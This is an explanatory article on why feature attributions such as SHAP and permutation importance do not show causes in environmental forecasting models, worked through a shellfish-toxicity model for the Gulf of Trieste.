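# Correlation and causation in explained environmental models: when feature attributions mislead decision-makers

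## Warnings, explanations and causes

Machine-learning models now forecast many environmental hazards, such as toxic algal blooms, floods and polluted air. Developers often publish an explanation with the forecast, usually a ranking of the inputs that contributed most to the prediction. This ranking describes the model, but it does not show whether the top inputs cause the hazard or whether changing them would affect it. Authorities that act on warnings could easily mistake a list of influential inputs for a list of things worth changing.

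### What an early warning system does

The glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes an *early warning system* as an "integrated system of hazard monitoring, forecasting and prediction", together with risk assessment, communication and preparedness, that lets people act before a hazardous event. Effective systems may have four parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, an official channel for the warning, and people who are ready to respond. If one part fails, the whole system can fail. Even an accurate forecasting model is therefore only one component, and its output has to reach someone who can act on it.

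Harmful algal blooms are often a concern for food-safety authorities. Of the 3,400 to 4,000 described species of marine microalgae, only 1 to 2% are harmful, according to guidance from the UN's food agency and two other international bodies (FAO, 2023). When these species multiply, they can discolour the water, kill fish or contaminate seafood. Mussels feed by filtering seawater, so they accumulate toxins from the algae they eat. People who then eat the mussels may get diarrhetic shellfish poisoning (DSP), a gastrointestinal illness. Its usual source in European waters is *Dinophysis*, a genus of single-celled algae.

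European Union law requires shellfish to be tested for toxins. Member states sample their production areas weekly to monthly throughout the year (Fernandes-Salvador, Davidson and colleagues, 2021, *Current Status of Forecasting Toxic Harmful Algae*). The limit for the main DSP toxins is 160 micrograms per kilogram of shellfish, and harvesting must stop in any area that exceeds it. Countries have some discretion over what to do while waiting for results. In Slovenia, sales normally stop only after a test confirms toxicity, but a change in the toxic plankton can sometimes trigger a precautionary closure (Marzidovšek, Francé and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable machine learning for predicting shellfish toxicity in the Adriatic Sea*). Galicia, which grows more than 90% of Spain's mussels, also closes areas as a precaution when risk factors are present and a confirming sample is missing. Molares-Ulloa,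 Fernandez-Blanco and colleagues (2022) studied machine learning as an aid to those decisions in *Machine Learning in management of precautionary closures caused by Lipophilic biotoxins*.

Closing a shellfish harvest too late lets contaminated mussels reach the market, and closing it needlessly costs growers income. Fernandes-Salvador and colleagues cite an estimate that *Dinophysis* and its toxins cut Scottish shellfish production by 15% a year. They judge that testing generally protects consumers well but gives growers no time to plan. Forecasts are meant to give growers and officials time to plan around a bloom, though they don't stop it. FAO distinguishes a nowcast, which describes present conditions using cell counts or satellite images, from a forecast, which uses a model to look ahead, and it asks for a lead time of at least two to three days.

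An official who closes a fishery because of a model's prediction has to defend that decision to the people who lose money by it, and an explanation of the prediction can help. Marzidovšek and colleagues, who built a model that predicts mussel toxicity in the Gulf of Trieste, argue that authorities need to understand why a model made a prediction before they can choose an appropriate response. In *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*, which covers environmental research, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) also give credibility and public trust as reasons to explain models. They add that opaque models make it hard to check whether the learned relationships are physically sensible.

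The usual explanation is a feature attribution. A feature is an input to the model, such as salinity or water temperature, and its attribution is a number measuring how much it contributed to a prediction or to the model's overall accuracy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of toxic mussels on average, but 60% today. An attribution method might assign most of the rise to a high count of *Dinophysis* cells and some to low salinity, with a small deduction for cool water. Methods calculate these contributions differently (the popular SHAP method uses a formula from game theory), but they all break down the model's output.

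### Three questions about one forecast

Take a mussel bay near a river mouth in late September. The river has run high for two weeks, and a model warns that the mussels will probably exceed the legal limit next week. Someone at the food-safety authority might ask:

- Will the mussels be toxic next week?
- What did the model rely on when it produced this warning?
- Would the mussels be less toxic if a dam upstream held the water back?

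A warning is about the future, an explanation is about the model, and a causal claim is about the effect of an action. They are easy to confuse because the same term, such as "river flow", can appear in all three.

Statisticians write the question about the future as P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given that we observe X. Here Y is "the mussels are toxic" and X is "the river is high". Anyone with good records can estimate this probability without a theory of why the mussels become toxic, by calculating the share of past high-flow weeks that had toxic mussels.

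Questions about actions concern P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs P(Y | X) with the question "How would seeing X change my belief in Y?" and P(Y | do(X)) with "What if I do X?" *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather.

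*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler that people tend to run in the dry season. If you see the sprinkler on, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. You can infer neither if you turned it on yourself, because in the mathematics your action removes the link from season to sprinkler and leaves every other relationship in place.

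The same distinction applies to the river. Suppose, for illustration, that river flow has no effect on the mussels and that the year splits into two equal halves. In the wet half, the river runs high in 80% of weeks and the mussels are toxic in 30% of weeks. In the dry half, the figures are 20% and 5%. Over the whole year, the mussels are toxic in 25% of high-flow weeks but only 10% of low-flow weeks. High flow is a useful warning sign because a high-flow week is probably in the wet half of the year. But the mussels will be toxic in 17.5% of weeks whether the dam operator keeps the flow high or low all year.

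If season (s) is the only common cause of flow and toxicity, the two quantities are:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, s) · P(s | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, s) · P(s)

Both formulas average the risk of toxic mussels over the seasons and differ only in the weights. The observational formula weights each season by its share of the weeks with that flow. The interventional formula uses the season's share of the whole year, because the operator's decision no longer depends on the season.

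A longer record would estimate the 25% and the 10% more precisely, but it would not move either towards 17.5%. A good score on test data that the developers kept out of training would not do so either. *Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026), which otherwise makes a strong case for prediction as the core of statistics, states that "no amount of held-out accuracy" turns the one probability into the other.

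The remaining question is about the model, and it can be answered correctly even when the model has learned nothing useful about mussels. Entering a lower river flow and rerunning the model shows only how the forecast responds to that input. In the invented example, a model trained on flow alone would lower its estimate from 25% to 10%, but the mussels would be as toxic as before. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

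### The vocabulary of causal graphs

Researchers draw causal graphs to determine when P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) differ. Arif and Massey (2023), in *Reducing bias in experimental ecology through directed acyclic graphs*, explain the conventions for ecologists. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and does not show how large the effect is. As *Causal evidence in health decision making* points out, a missing arrow means that the person drawing the graph assumes no causal relationship between the two variables.

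Marzidovšek and colleagues describe a chain of events in which river water lowers the salinity at the surface and the lighter fresh water settles on top of the heavier salt water. This layering can favour *Dinophysis*, which produces the toxin. The chain can be drawn as a graph: river flow → salinity → algae → toxin. The graph should also include season, which affects river flow through rain and the algae through warmth and light.

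| Term | Meaning | Coastal example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | An input that helps a model forecast an outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome | The calendar month helps to forecast toxic mussels |
| Driver | A real cause of the outcome | *Dinophysis* cells produce the toxin that builds up in mussels |
| Causal graph | A diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects | River flow → salinity → algae → toxin |
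| Confounder | A common cause of two variables, which makes them move together | Season affects both river flow and algal growth |
| Mediator | A variable through which a cause acts on an outcome | Salinity passes the effect of river flow on to the algae |
| Collider | A variable with two causes; holding it fixed links those causes artificially | River flow and wind both change the salinity at the surface |

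Many environmental papers call any strong predictor a "driver". In what follows the word means a real cause and nothing weaker.

The labels matter because they determine which variables an analyst should hold fixed when comparing cases. Under Arif and Massey's rules, an analyst estimating the effect of river flow on toxin would compare high-flow and low-flow weeks within the same season, so that the confounder cannot create a difference. In the invented figures above, the difference then disappears. Ignoring a confounder can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Byrnes and Dee (2025), in *Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables*, imagine a long survey of fish and their habitat with no record of fishing. If fishing declined in the same years that habitat shrank, an analyst might conclude that habitat is bad for fish.

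A mediator, by contrast, should not be held fixed. If the river affects the algae by changing salinity, comparing only weeks of equal salinity hides the effect the analyst is looking for. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between otherwise unrelated variables. For example, wind stirs up saltier water from below, which offsets the fresh water from the river. Among days with the same surface salinity, those with high river flow will therefore tend to be windier, even if flow and wind are unrelated. Salinity is a mediator in the first example and a collider in the second because these labels describe a variable's role in a particular question.

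A well-run experiment avoids much of this trouble. When researchers assign the values of X at random, nothing else in the system determines X, and the arrows into it disappear from the graph. Nobody can randomize the flow of a large river or the time of year, so most environmental models learn from monitoring records, where those arrows remain. A developer who wants accurate forecasts also has no reason to follow the rules about which variables to hold fixed. Byrnes and Dee note that the scores statisticians use to pick good predictive models may favour models that include colliders and other variables that spoil a causal estimate.

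### Taking one answer for another

The central problem is that people mistake an explanation of what a model relied on for a prediction of what would happen if they acted. The two sometimes agree, which partly explains why the habit is hard to break. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) examined both in five small simulated systems with known causal graphs. They trained a standard predictive model on each system and compared the inputs' SHAP importance with the effect of intervening on them. A direct cause of the outcome scored high on both measures.

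One variable was an effect of the outcome and still received high importance, although changing it would not have changed the outcome. Another variable was a cause that acted entirely through a mediator. The model gave it little importance because the mediator already carried the same information, yet intervening on it had a large effect. Similarly, a model of the bay that includes both salinity and river flow might assign nearly all the importance to salinity. A dam operator would conclude from that ranking that river flow hardly matters, even though it is the only part of the causal chain the operator can control. The two errors were found in toy systems, which establish that such errors happen but give little evidence of how often. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal alternative to the usual scores, describes the same two errors in general terms.

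Researchers who know that feature attributions are not causal can still describe them in causal terms. Yan and colleagues warn that importance scores are "descriptive rather than causal" and that overreading them can lead to misguided interventions. Earlier in the same tutorial, they write that SHAP helps to translate predictive models into "mechanistic understanding" and that interpretable models yield "actionable guidance" for environmental management. Marzidovšek and colleagues are more careful. They call the influential inputs of their Trieste model "drivers" but add in the same sentence that this influence on the predictions does not prove causality, a caveat that officials will miss if they see only the chart of ranked inputs.

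## What a feature attribution measures

A chart of ranked inputs usually comes from permutation importance or SHAP. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input across many cases. A SHAP value measures how much an input contributed to one prediction. To rank the inputs of a whole model, analysts combine the sizes of many SHAP values. Marzidovšek and colleagues used both methods on their Trieste model.

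Both calculations are easier to follow on an invented model that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each of which is true or false on a given day: rain, and low salinity at the surface. Its prediction is:

probability of toxic mussels = 0.1 + 0.4 × (low salinity)

Low salinity counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. The model receives the rain record but does not use it. Half of all days are rainy and half have low salinity. Salinity is low on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. Suppose also that the model is right about the risk, so the mussels are toxic on 50% of low-salinity days and 10% of other days, whether or not it rains.

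### Permutation importance

To compute permutation importance, an analyst scores the trained model on test data, shuffles one input's values among the rows, and scores the same model again. Shuffling keeps the values but breaks their link to the outcome and the other inputs. The input's importance is the resulting loss of accuracy.

In the invented model, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for safe) is 0.17. Shuffling rain leaves this error unchanged, so rain has an importance of 0. Shuffling salinity raises the error to 0.25, which gives salinity an importance of 0.08. Some importances in the Trieste model were negative. Marzidovšek and colleagues explain that shuffling can improve the score by chance when the dataset is small, and they treat inputs with negative importances as having little or no significance for the predictions.

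Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. After the shuffle, half of the rainy days have high salinity, compared with 10% in the real records. The invented model is a simple formula and can handle these days, but a random forest was trained on few of them and has to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows on simulated data that much of the scoring uses points far from the training data, where forests predict poorly, which makes correlated inputs look more important than they are.

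*TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for this bias, describes two alternatives. An analyst can shuffle an input only among rows where the other inputs are similar, or can remove the input's effect and retrain the model. For salinity in the invented example, the choice makes a large difference:

| What the analyst does | Error afterwards | Importance of salinity |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles salinity across all days | 0.250 | 0.080 |
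| Shuffles it separately among rainy days and among dry days | 0.199 | 0.029 |
| Removes it and retrains the model on rain alone | 0.184 | 0.014 |

Salinity's importance shrinks because rain carries much of the same information. A developer needs the top row to see how heavily the existing model relies on its salinity column, and the bottom row to decide whether to remove a salinity sensor.

### The Shapley formula

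SHAP uses a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for these calculations, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the idea to model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee popularised it in 2017 under the name SHAP.

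For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The *value function* v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in expected output when input j becomes known in addition to those in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j if the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

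Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, list four properties that only this formula satisfies together. The shares add up to the whole payoff, players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives zero, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. These are rules for fair division, and none of them concerns causation.

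The number of sets doubles with every input. The Trieste data have 14 inputs and so 16,384 possible sets, which is why software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. With two inputs, the formula is just an average over the two possible orders:

φ(salinity) = ½ [v(salinity) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(both) − v(rain)]

### Two ways to leave an input out

A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so an analyst who wants v(S) has to fill in the absent ones somehow. The *marginal* value draws them from the overall records and ignores their links with the known inputs. The *conditional* value draws them only from cases that match the known inputs:

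marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, E is an average, x_S stands for the known inputs at today's values and X_rest for the absent ones.

If the model predicts 0.5 for a rainy day with low salinity and its average prediction is 0.3, the feature attributions divide the difference of 0.2 between the inputs.

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
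|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Low salinity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The columns differ only where rain is known and salinity is not. The marginal calculation still gives low salinity its overall probability of 50%, so the expected output is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. The conditional calculation uses the 90% that applies on rainy days and arrives at 0.46. The formula then gives:

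- **Marginal:** salinity ½(0.20) + ½(0.20) = 0.20, and rain ½(0) + ½(0) = 0.
- **Conditional:** salinity ½(0.20) + ½(0.04) = 0.12, and rain ½(0.16) + ½(0) = 0.08.

Both pairs add up to 0.20. If rain and salinity were independent, the conditional value for rain alone would also be 0.30, and the two methods would give the same answer. Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, the two value functions agree only when the inputs are mutually independent, which environmental inputs rarely are.

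*Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function. Rain's marginal score of 0 shows that the model does not use the rain record. Rain is still informative, since the mussels are toxic on 46% of rainy days and 14% of dry ones. It could even drive toxicity, if it acts through salinity as river flow does in the earlier dam example.

Readers often cannot tell which value function a published chart uses. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, use marginal values by default but also offer another option. The methods section of the Trieste study names the software's TreeExplainer but not the value function.

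### What changing the salinity would do

An official who sees these scores may wonder what would happen if the water were saltier. Entering high salinity into the model lowers its output from 0.5 to 0.1, a fall of 0.4. Neither 0.20 nor 0.12 matches this fall, because SHAP compares today with an average day, not a high-salinity day.

The effect on the mussels could be anything from the full 0.4 to nothing. Here are two possible accounts of the bay:

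- Low salinity itself favours the toxic algae. Keeping the water salty would cut today's risk from 50% to 10%.
- A plume of river water carries toxic algae into the bay and also lowers the salinity. Making the water saltier would leave the algae where they are, and the risk would stay at 50%.

If the plume is present on exactly the days when salinity is low, both accounts produce identical monitoring records. The developer would train the same model on either set and compute the same permutation importances and SHAP values, whichever value function they chose. The official could not learn which account is true by analysing the model further. Methods such as *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore add outside causal knowledge to the calculation.

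### Interventions on a model and on the sea

Many papers and software packages call marginal SHAP values "interventional", which sounds like what an official needs. The argument for the term comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal values were themselves the right quantity.

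Their argument treats the trained model as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output. This is true of any computer program, however the measured quantities relate to each other outside it. To find the effect of one input on the output, an analyst sets that input and leaves the others alone. Setting it gives no information about the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of interventions:

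E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value. Janzing and colleagues support the marginal value with the example of a model that returns its first input, in data where a second input always equals the first. Conditional values assign half the credit to the second input, which the model never uses, while marginal values assign it none.

Y in this equation is the model's output and, as Janzing and colleagues stress in a footnote, "not a property of the external world". They use separate symbols for the true feature of an object and the number entered into the algorithm. For the mussel bay, these are the salinity of the water and the salinity entry in a spreadsheet. Editing the entry changes only the forecast. Making the bay saltier, perhaps by holding back the river, could also change the nutrients, the layering of the water and the number of algae.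 The "interventional" label is therefore accurate only for changes to the spreadsheet.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also notes that marginal values match an intervention only under a causal graph with no dependencies among the features. That assumption is reasonable for spreadsheet entries, which an analyst can edit one by one, but for the bay it would mean that rain has no effect on salinity.

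Researchers still disagree about which value function to use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with Janzing and colleagues and calls the conditional approach unsound from a causal perspective. *shapr* argues for conditional values because marginal ones require running the model on implausible combinations of inputs, where its output has little practical meaning. Janzing and colleagues report experiments in which marginal values came closer to the correct attributions of linear models. But they defined the correct attribution as each input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average, and a supporter of conditional values need not accept that definition.

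Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values, as expected, since marginal values credit only the features the model uses.

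In another test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of those genes. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. The researchers had built the response directly from the 40 genes, so there was no hidden confounder and no gene that responded to the outcome. Monitoring records may contain either problem, so this result does not show that conditional values find causes in them.

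A variable can also score high without being a cause when analysts apply the Shapley formula to a model's accuracy instead of its output. Ma and Tourani constructed an example in which three variables cause both the outcome and a fourth variable, which has no effect on the outcome. The fourth variable received a score of 0.26, and each of the three causes received 0.16. The fourth scored higher because it summarises all three causes in one number, which makes it the best single predictor, although it adds no predictive information once the three causes are known.

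### Why methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees considered results to disagree when the top inputs, their order or their signs did not match. Different raw numbers did not bother them, since the methods use different scales.

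The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for a text model with many more inputs. On images, disagreement depended on the unit of analysis. Two methods agreed closely about large image regions, while others had almost no correlation when ranking single pixels. Four of the six methods need gradients and cannot be applied to a random forest, so we can infer little from these results about how often an analyst of the Trieste model would encounter such disagreement.

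In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. An official who picks the explanation that looks most sensible will tend to confirm what they already believe. The study also asked about everyday practice, and 86% of the responses, which came from only 14 people, described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements.

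Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace it to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines an absent input and which reference case it compares the prediction with. Permutation importance and SHAP can also differ without either being wrong. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, the input involved may shift its predictions a lot (large SHAP values) without making them more accurate (permutation importance near zero).

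*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP cannot answer some questions about a model. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own function.

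The theorem concerns using an attribution to predict how the model's output would respond to a modest change in one input, for instance whether it would rise or fall. If the model can be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

A model with salinity as its only input shows why. By completeness, salinity's SHAP value equals today's prediction minus the average prediction, say 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. That value doesn't determine whether the forecast for slightly fresher water would be higher, lower or the same. A developer could change the model's curve on either side of today's salinity and adjust it elsewhere to keep the average at 0.3, and the SHAP value would still be 0.2. The proof uses the same method with more inputs.

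To test whether their worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case in question sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. However, attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models, including the invented one above. The theorem's formal assumptions exclude random forests, which predict in steps, and the experiments did not include them, but the one-input example works just as well with a stepped curve.

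Bilodeau and colleagues show that satisfying the theorem's two requirements does not help a user predict how the model will respond. SHAP satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement unavoidable.

They propose running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which is a dependable way to learn how its forecast responds. In one example with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. This calculation depends on an assumption about how sharply the output can change.

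### Equations that anyone can read

Using a model that needs no separate explanation might avoid these problems. *Highly explainable predictive models with DoME* (Molares-Ulloa, Rivero and colleagues, 2026) tries this for shellfish closures in Galicia. DoME (Development of Mathematical Expressions) starts with a constant and builds an equation step by step, adding inputs and arithmetic operations where they reduce the error. The researchers trained one model for each of five estuaries to predict whether a production area would be open or closed on Monday, when officials have no fresh test results because sampling stops at the weekend. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed closures and false alarms, was 97.8%. Six other machine-learning methods scored between 85% and 89%.

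The published equation for the Ares-Betanzos estuary uses 15 inputs. Its overall shape is:

Monday's status = step( 1.73 × [ Friday's status − 0.00089 × water temperature × (a long expression) ] )

The step function turns the result into "open" or "closed". The long expression contains nutrients, pigments, algal counts and the layering of the water, and its largest constant is about 36.7. The paper does not say how the inputs were scaled. If temperature is in degrees Celsius and a closed area counts as 1, that constant alone gives a correction of about 0.49 at 15 °C. The equation would then repeat Friday's status unless the other terms were large enough to change it. The paper does not compare DoME with the simple rule of repeating Friday's status.

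Friday's status is a good predictor because mussels that are toxic on Friday are often still toxic on Monday. It is not a cause, since reopening the area on Friday would not make the mussels any safer. The nitrate terms also don't show what would happen if farms upstream used less fertiliser. Every coefficient is visible, but DoME, like other methods, chose them to reduce prediction error in monitoring records. The equation does give insight into "the factors driving the predictions", as the paper's abstract promises. But the paper offers no causal evidence to support its conclusion, which promises decision-makers a better understanding of "the factors influencing these phenomena".

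### Checking a model

Attributions are still useful when a developer wants to know about the model, which is often the case. Chen and colleagues consider marginal values the best choice for most uses of explainable AI because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. If a hospital's model relies on a watermark in its X-ray images, or a bloom forecast relies on the identification number of a sampling station, the developer should find out before anyone acts on the predictions. The problem is the model's use of the input, so nobody has to establish what causes the disease or the bloom.

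Conditional values can also help a developer find out whether a model has indirect access to information that somebody deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index. Conditional values still assigned importance to body mass index because it was correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. The researchers note that a plain correlation analysis can also reveal this kind of indirect access.

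The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues calls for caution even here, because one of the tasks SHAP did poorly at was detecting reliance on a spurious input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation, which seems about right. A surprising attribution is a good reason to run a direct test. In the Galician case, a developer who noticed the weight on Friday's status could score the model on only the weekends when an area's status changed, because repeating Friday's status is always wrong on those weekends.

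## A worked case: predicting toxic mussels in the Gulf of Trieste

Marzidovšek and colleagues published their data and code, two importance rankings and a full explanation of one forecast, so readers can follow their Trieste model from the water samples to the explanation an official might see. Oddly, "September" lowered the explained forecast, even though the mussels were toxic and the sample came from September, the month with the most positive tests.

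### Twenty-eight years of monitoring

Slovenian farms grow up to 700 tonnes of mussels a year in three protected bays in the Gulf of Trieste, the northernmost part of the Adriatic Sea. Since 1994, a national programme has counted toxic algae at the farms and tested the mussels for toxins. Marzidovšek and colleagues combined these records up to 2021 with local weather data and the flow of the Soča, the gulf's main river.

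Each row of their dataset starts with a water sample. A script paired the sample with the first toxin test at the same farm in the following 30 days. The thesis by Marzidovšek (2024), *Explainable Machine Learning Techniques for Applications in Life Sciences*, reprints the later journal version of the study, which gives an average gap of six days between sample and test. The model receives 14 inputs:

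| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Algae | Cells per litre of *Dinophysis fortii*, *D. caudata*, *D. sacculus*, *D. tripos* and *Phalacroma rotundatum*, plus the total for all DSP-producing species |
| Sea surface | Temperature and salinity |
| Weather over the previous 20 days | Average air temperature, average wind speed, total rain, total hours of sunshine |
| River over the previous 30 days | Daily flow of the Soča, added up |
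| Calendar | Month |

The outcome is a positive or negative toxin test. Of 1,132 tests, 136 (12%) were positive. Until 2014, the laboratory injected mussel extract into three mice and recorded a positive if at least two died. It then switched to measuring the toxins chemically, and the researchers counted a result as positive above 176 micrograms per kilogram, which is the legal limit of 160 plus the laboratory's measurement uncertainty.

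The mouse and chemical tests measure slightly different things. Reguera, Riobó and colleagues (2014) explain in *Dinophysis Toxins* that the mouse test also responds to pectenotoxins and yessotoxins, two groups of algal toxins that do not cause diarrhoea. The journal version of the Trieste study cites a comparison in which mouse and chemical results agreed well. But Henigman, Mozetic and colleagues (2024) found in *Okadaic acid as a major problem for the seafood safety (Mytilus galloprovincialis)* that only 17 of 446 chemical tests in the same waters exceeded the limit between 2014 and 2019. Most of the 136 positives therefore probably come from the mouse test, and some of them may reflect toxins that do not cause DSP.

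### Training and testing the forest

After dropping 44 rows with missing values, the researchers found that toxic and safe cases overlapped heavily, with nearly identical water samples preceding toxic mussels in some cases and safe mussels in others. They suspected noise in the data and used the Edited Nearest Neighbours method to delete 211 "conflicting" negatives, meaning safe cases that closely resembled toxic ones. This left 745 negatives and 132 positives. According to the journal version, the deletion improved the models' performance.

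Deleting these cases also made the test easier. The researchers removed them, 22% of the usable negatives, before they split the data, so the test set lacked them too. An official would still encounter weeks when conditions look dangerous but the mussels are safe, and those weeks are the most likely to produce false alarms.

The researchers then randomly assigned 70% of the remaining rows to training and 30% to testing, with the same share of positives in each set. A random split can put samples from the same bloom in both sets, so the test scores measure how well a model fills gaps in a record it has mostly seen. The model could perform worse in a new year.

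Toxic cases were still rare, so the researchers rebalanced the training data in two steps. First, they used a method called SMOTE to create artificial positives, each somewhere between a real positive and a similar one. Because month is a single number, an artificial case between a June positive and an October positive could fall in August. Then they discarded negatives at random until there were two for every positive. With the best settings for the random forest, SMOTE would increase the positives in the training data from about 92 to about 209, so more than half would be artificial.

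They trained four kinds of model and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that were correct. Recall is the share of toxic cases it caught, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The average scores were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
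| Decision tree | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Each test set contained about 40 toxic cases. At these average scores, the forest would catch about 24 of them, miss 16 and raise 8 false alarms. Restoring a proportional share of the deleted negatives would add about 63 safe cases to each test set. If the forest raised a false alarm on a quarter of those, its precision would fall from 0.74 to about 0.5. The quarter is only an illustration, but the example shows how much precision could depend on the deletion.

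Marzidovšek and colleagues propose using the forecast alongside laboratory testing. If it replaced testing, missing four toxic cases in ten would be unacceptable. They suggest that a working system should favour recall because the laboratory can check false alarms. However, the forest's precision drops steeply once recall rises above about 0.6, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

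### What the models relied on

The researchers ranked the inputs of one typical forest model using permutation importance and SHAP. Both methods put *D. fortii* first. Permutation importance put the total count of DSP-producing algae second and the flow of the Soča third, while SHAP put *D. caudata* second and the total count third. High counts raised the forecast, while low river flow, high salinity and low air temperature tended to reduce it.

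The rankings agree on the top input, but two of their leading inputs overlap because the total count includes *D. fortii*. Shuffling the *D. fortii* column therefore leaves some of its information in the total.

A decision tree gives a simpler picture. The researchers trained this one on all the data, including the test cases. It reduces the forecast to a few rules:

1. If there are more than 30 cells of *D. fortii* per litre, predict toxic mussels.
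2. Otherwise, if *D. caudata* is absent, predict safe mussels.
3. If *D. caudata* is present, predict toxic mussels when salinity is 36.17 or lower, and safe mussels when it is higher.

A grower could easily apply these rules, and the researchers recommend the thresholds as warning indicators. But trees of this kind had an average F1 score of only 0.43. In the journal version, the researchers add that the thresholds should be treated with caution because the monitoring programme had changed how it collected algae. Some early counts came from plankton nets, and the researchers multiplied those by 100 to make them comparable with the rest. A threshold of 30 cells is quite sensitive to this adjustment.

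Nor does the salinity threshold show that saltier water would make the mussels safer.

### Which of these inputs are known causes

The evidence that *D. fortii* makes mussels toxic comes from outside the model. After mass poisonings in Japan in 1976 and 1977, researchers analysed plankton samples containing increasing proportions of *D. fortii* and identified it as the source. Such samples still contain other organisms, and a cell may hold toxins from its prey. Reguera and colleagues therefore accept a species as a toxin producer only if it produces the toxin in a laboratory culture. Nobody managed to culture any *Dinophysis* species until 2006.

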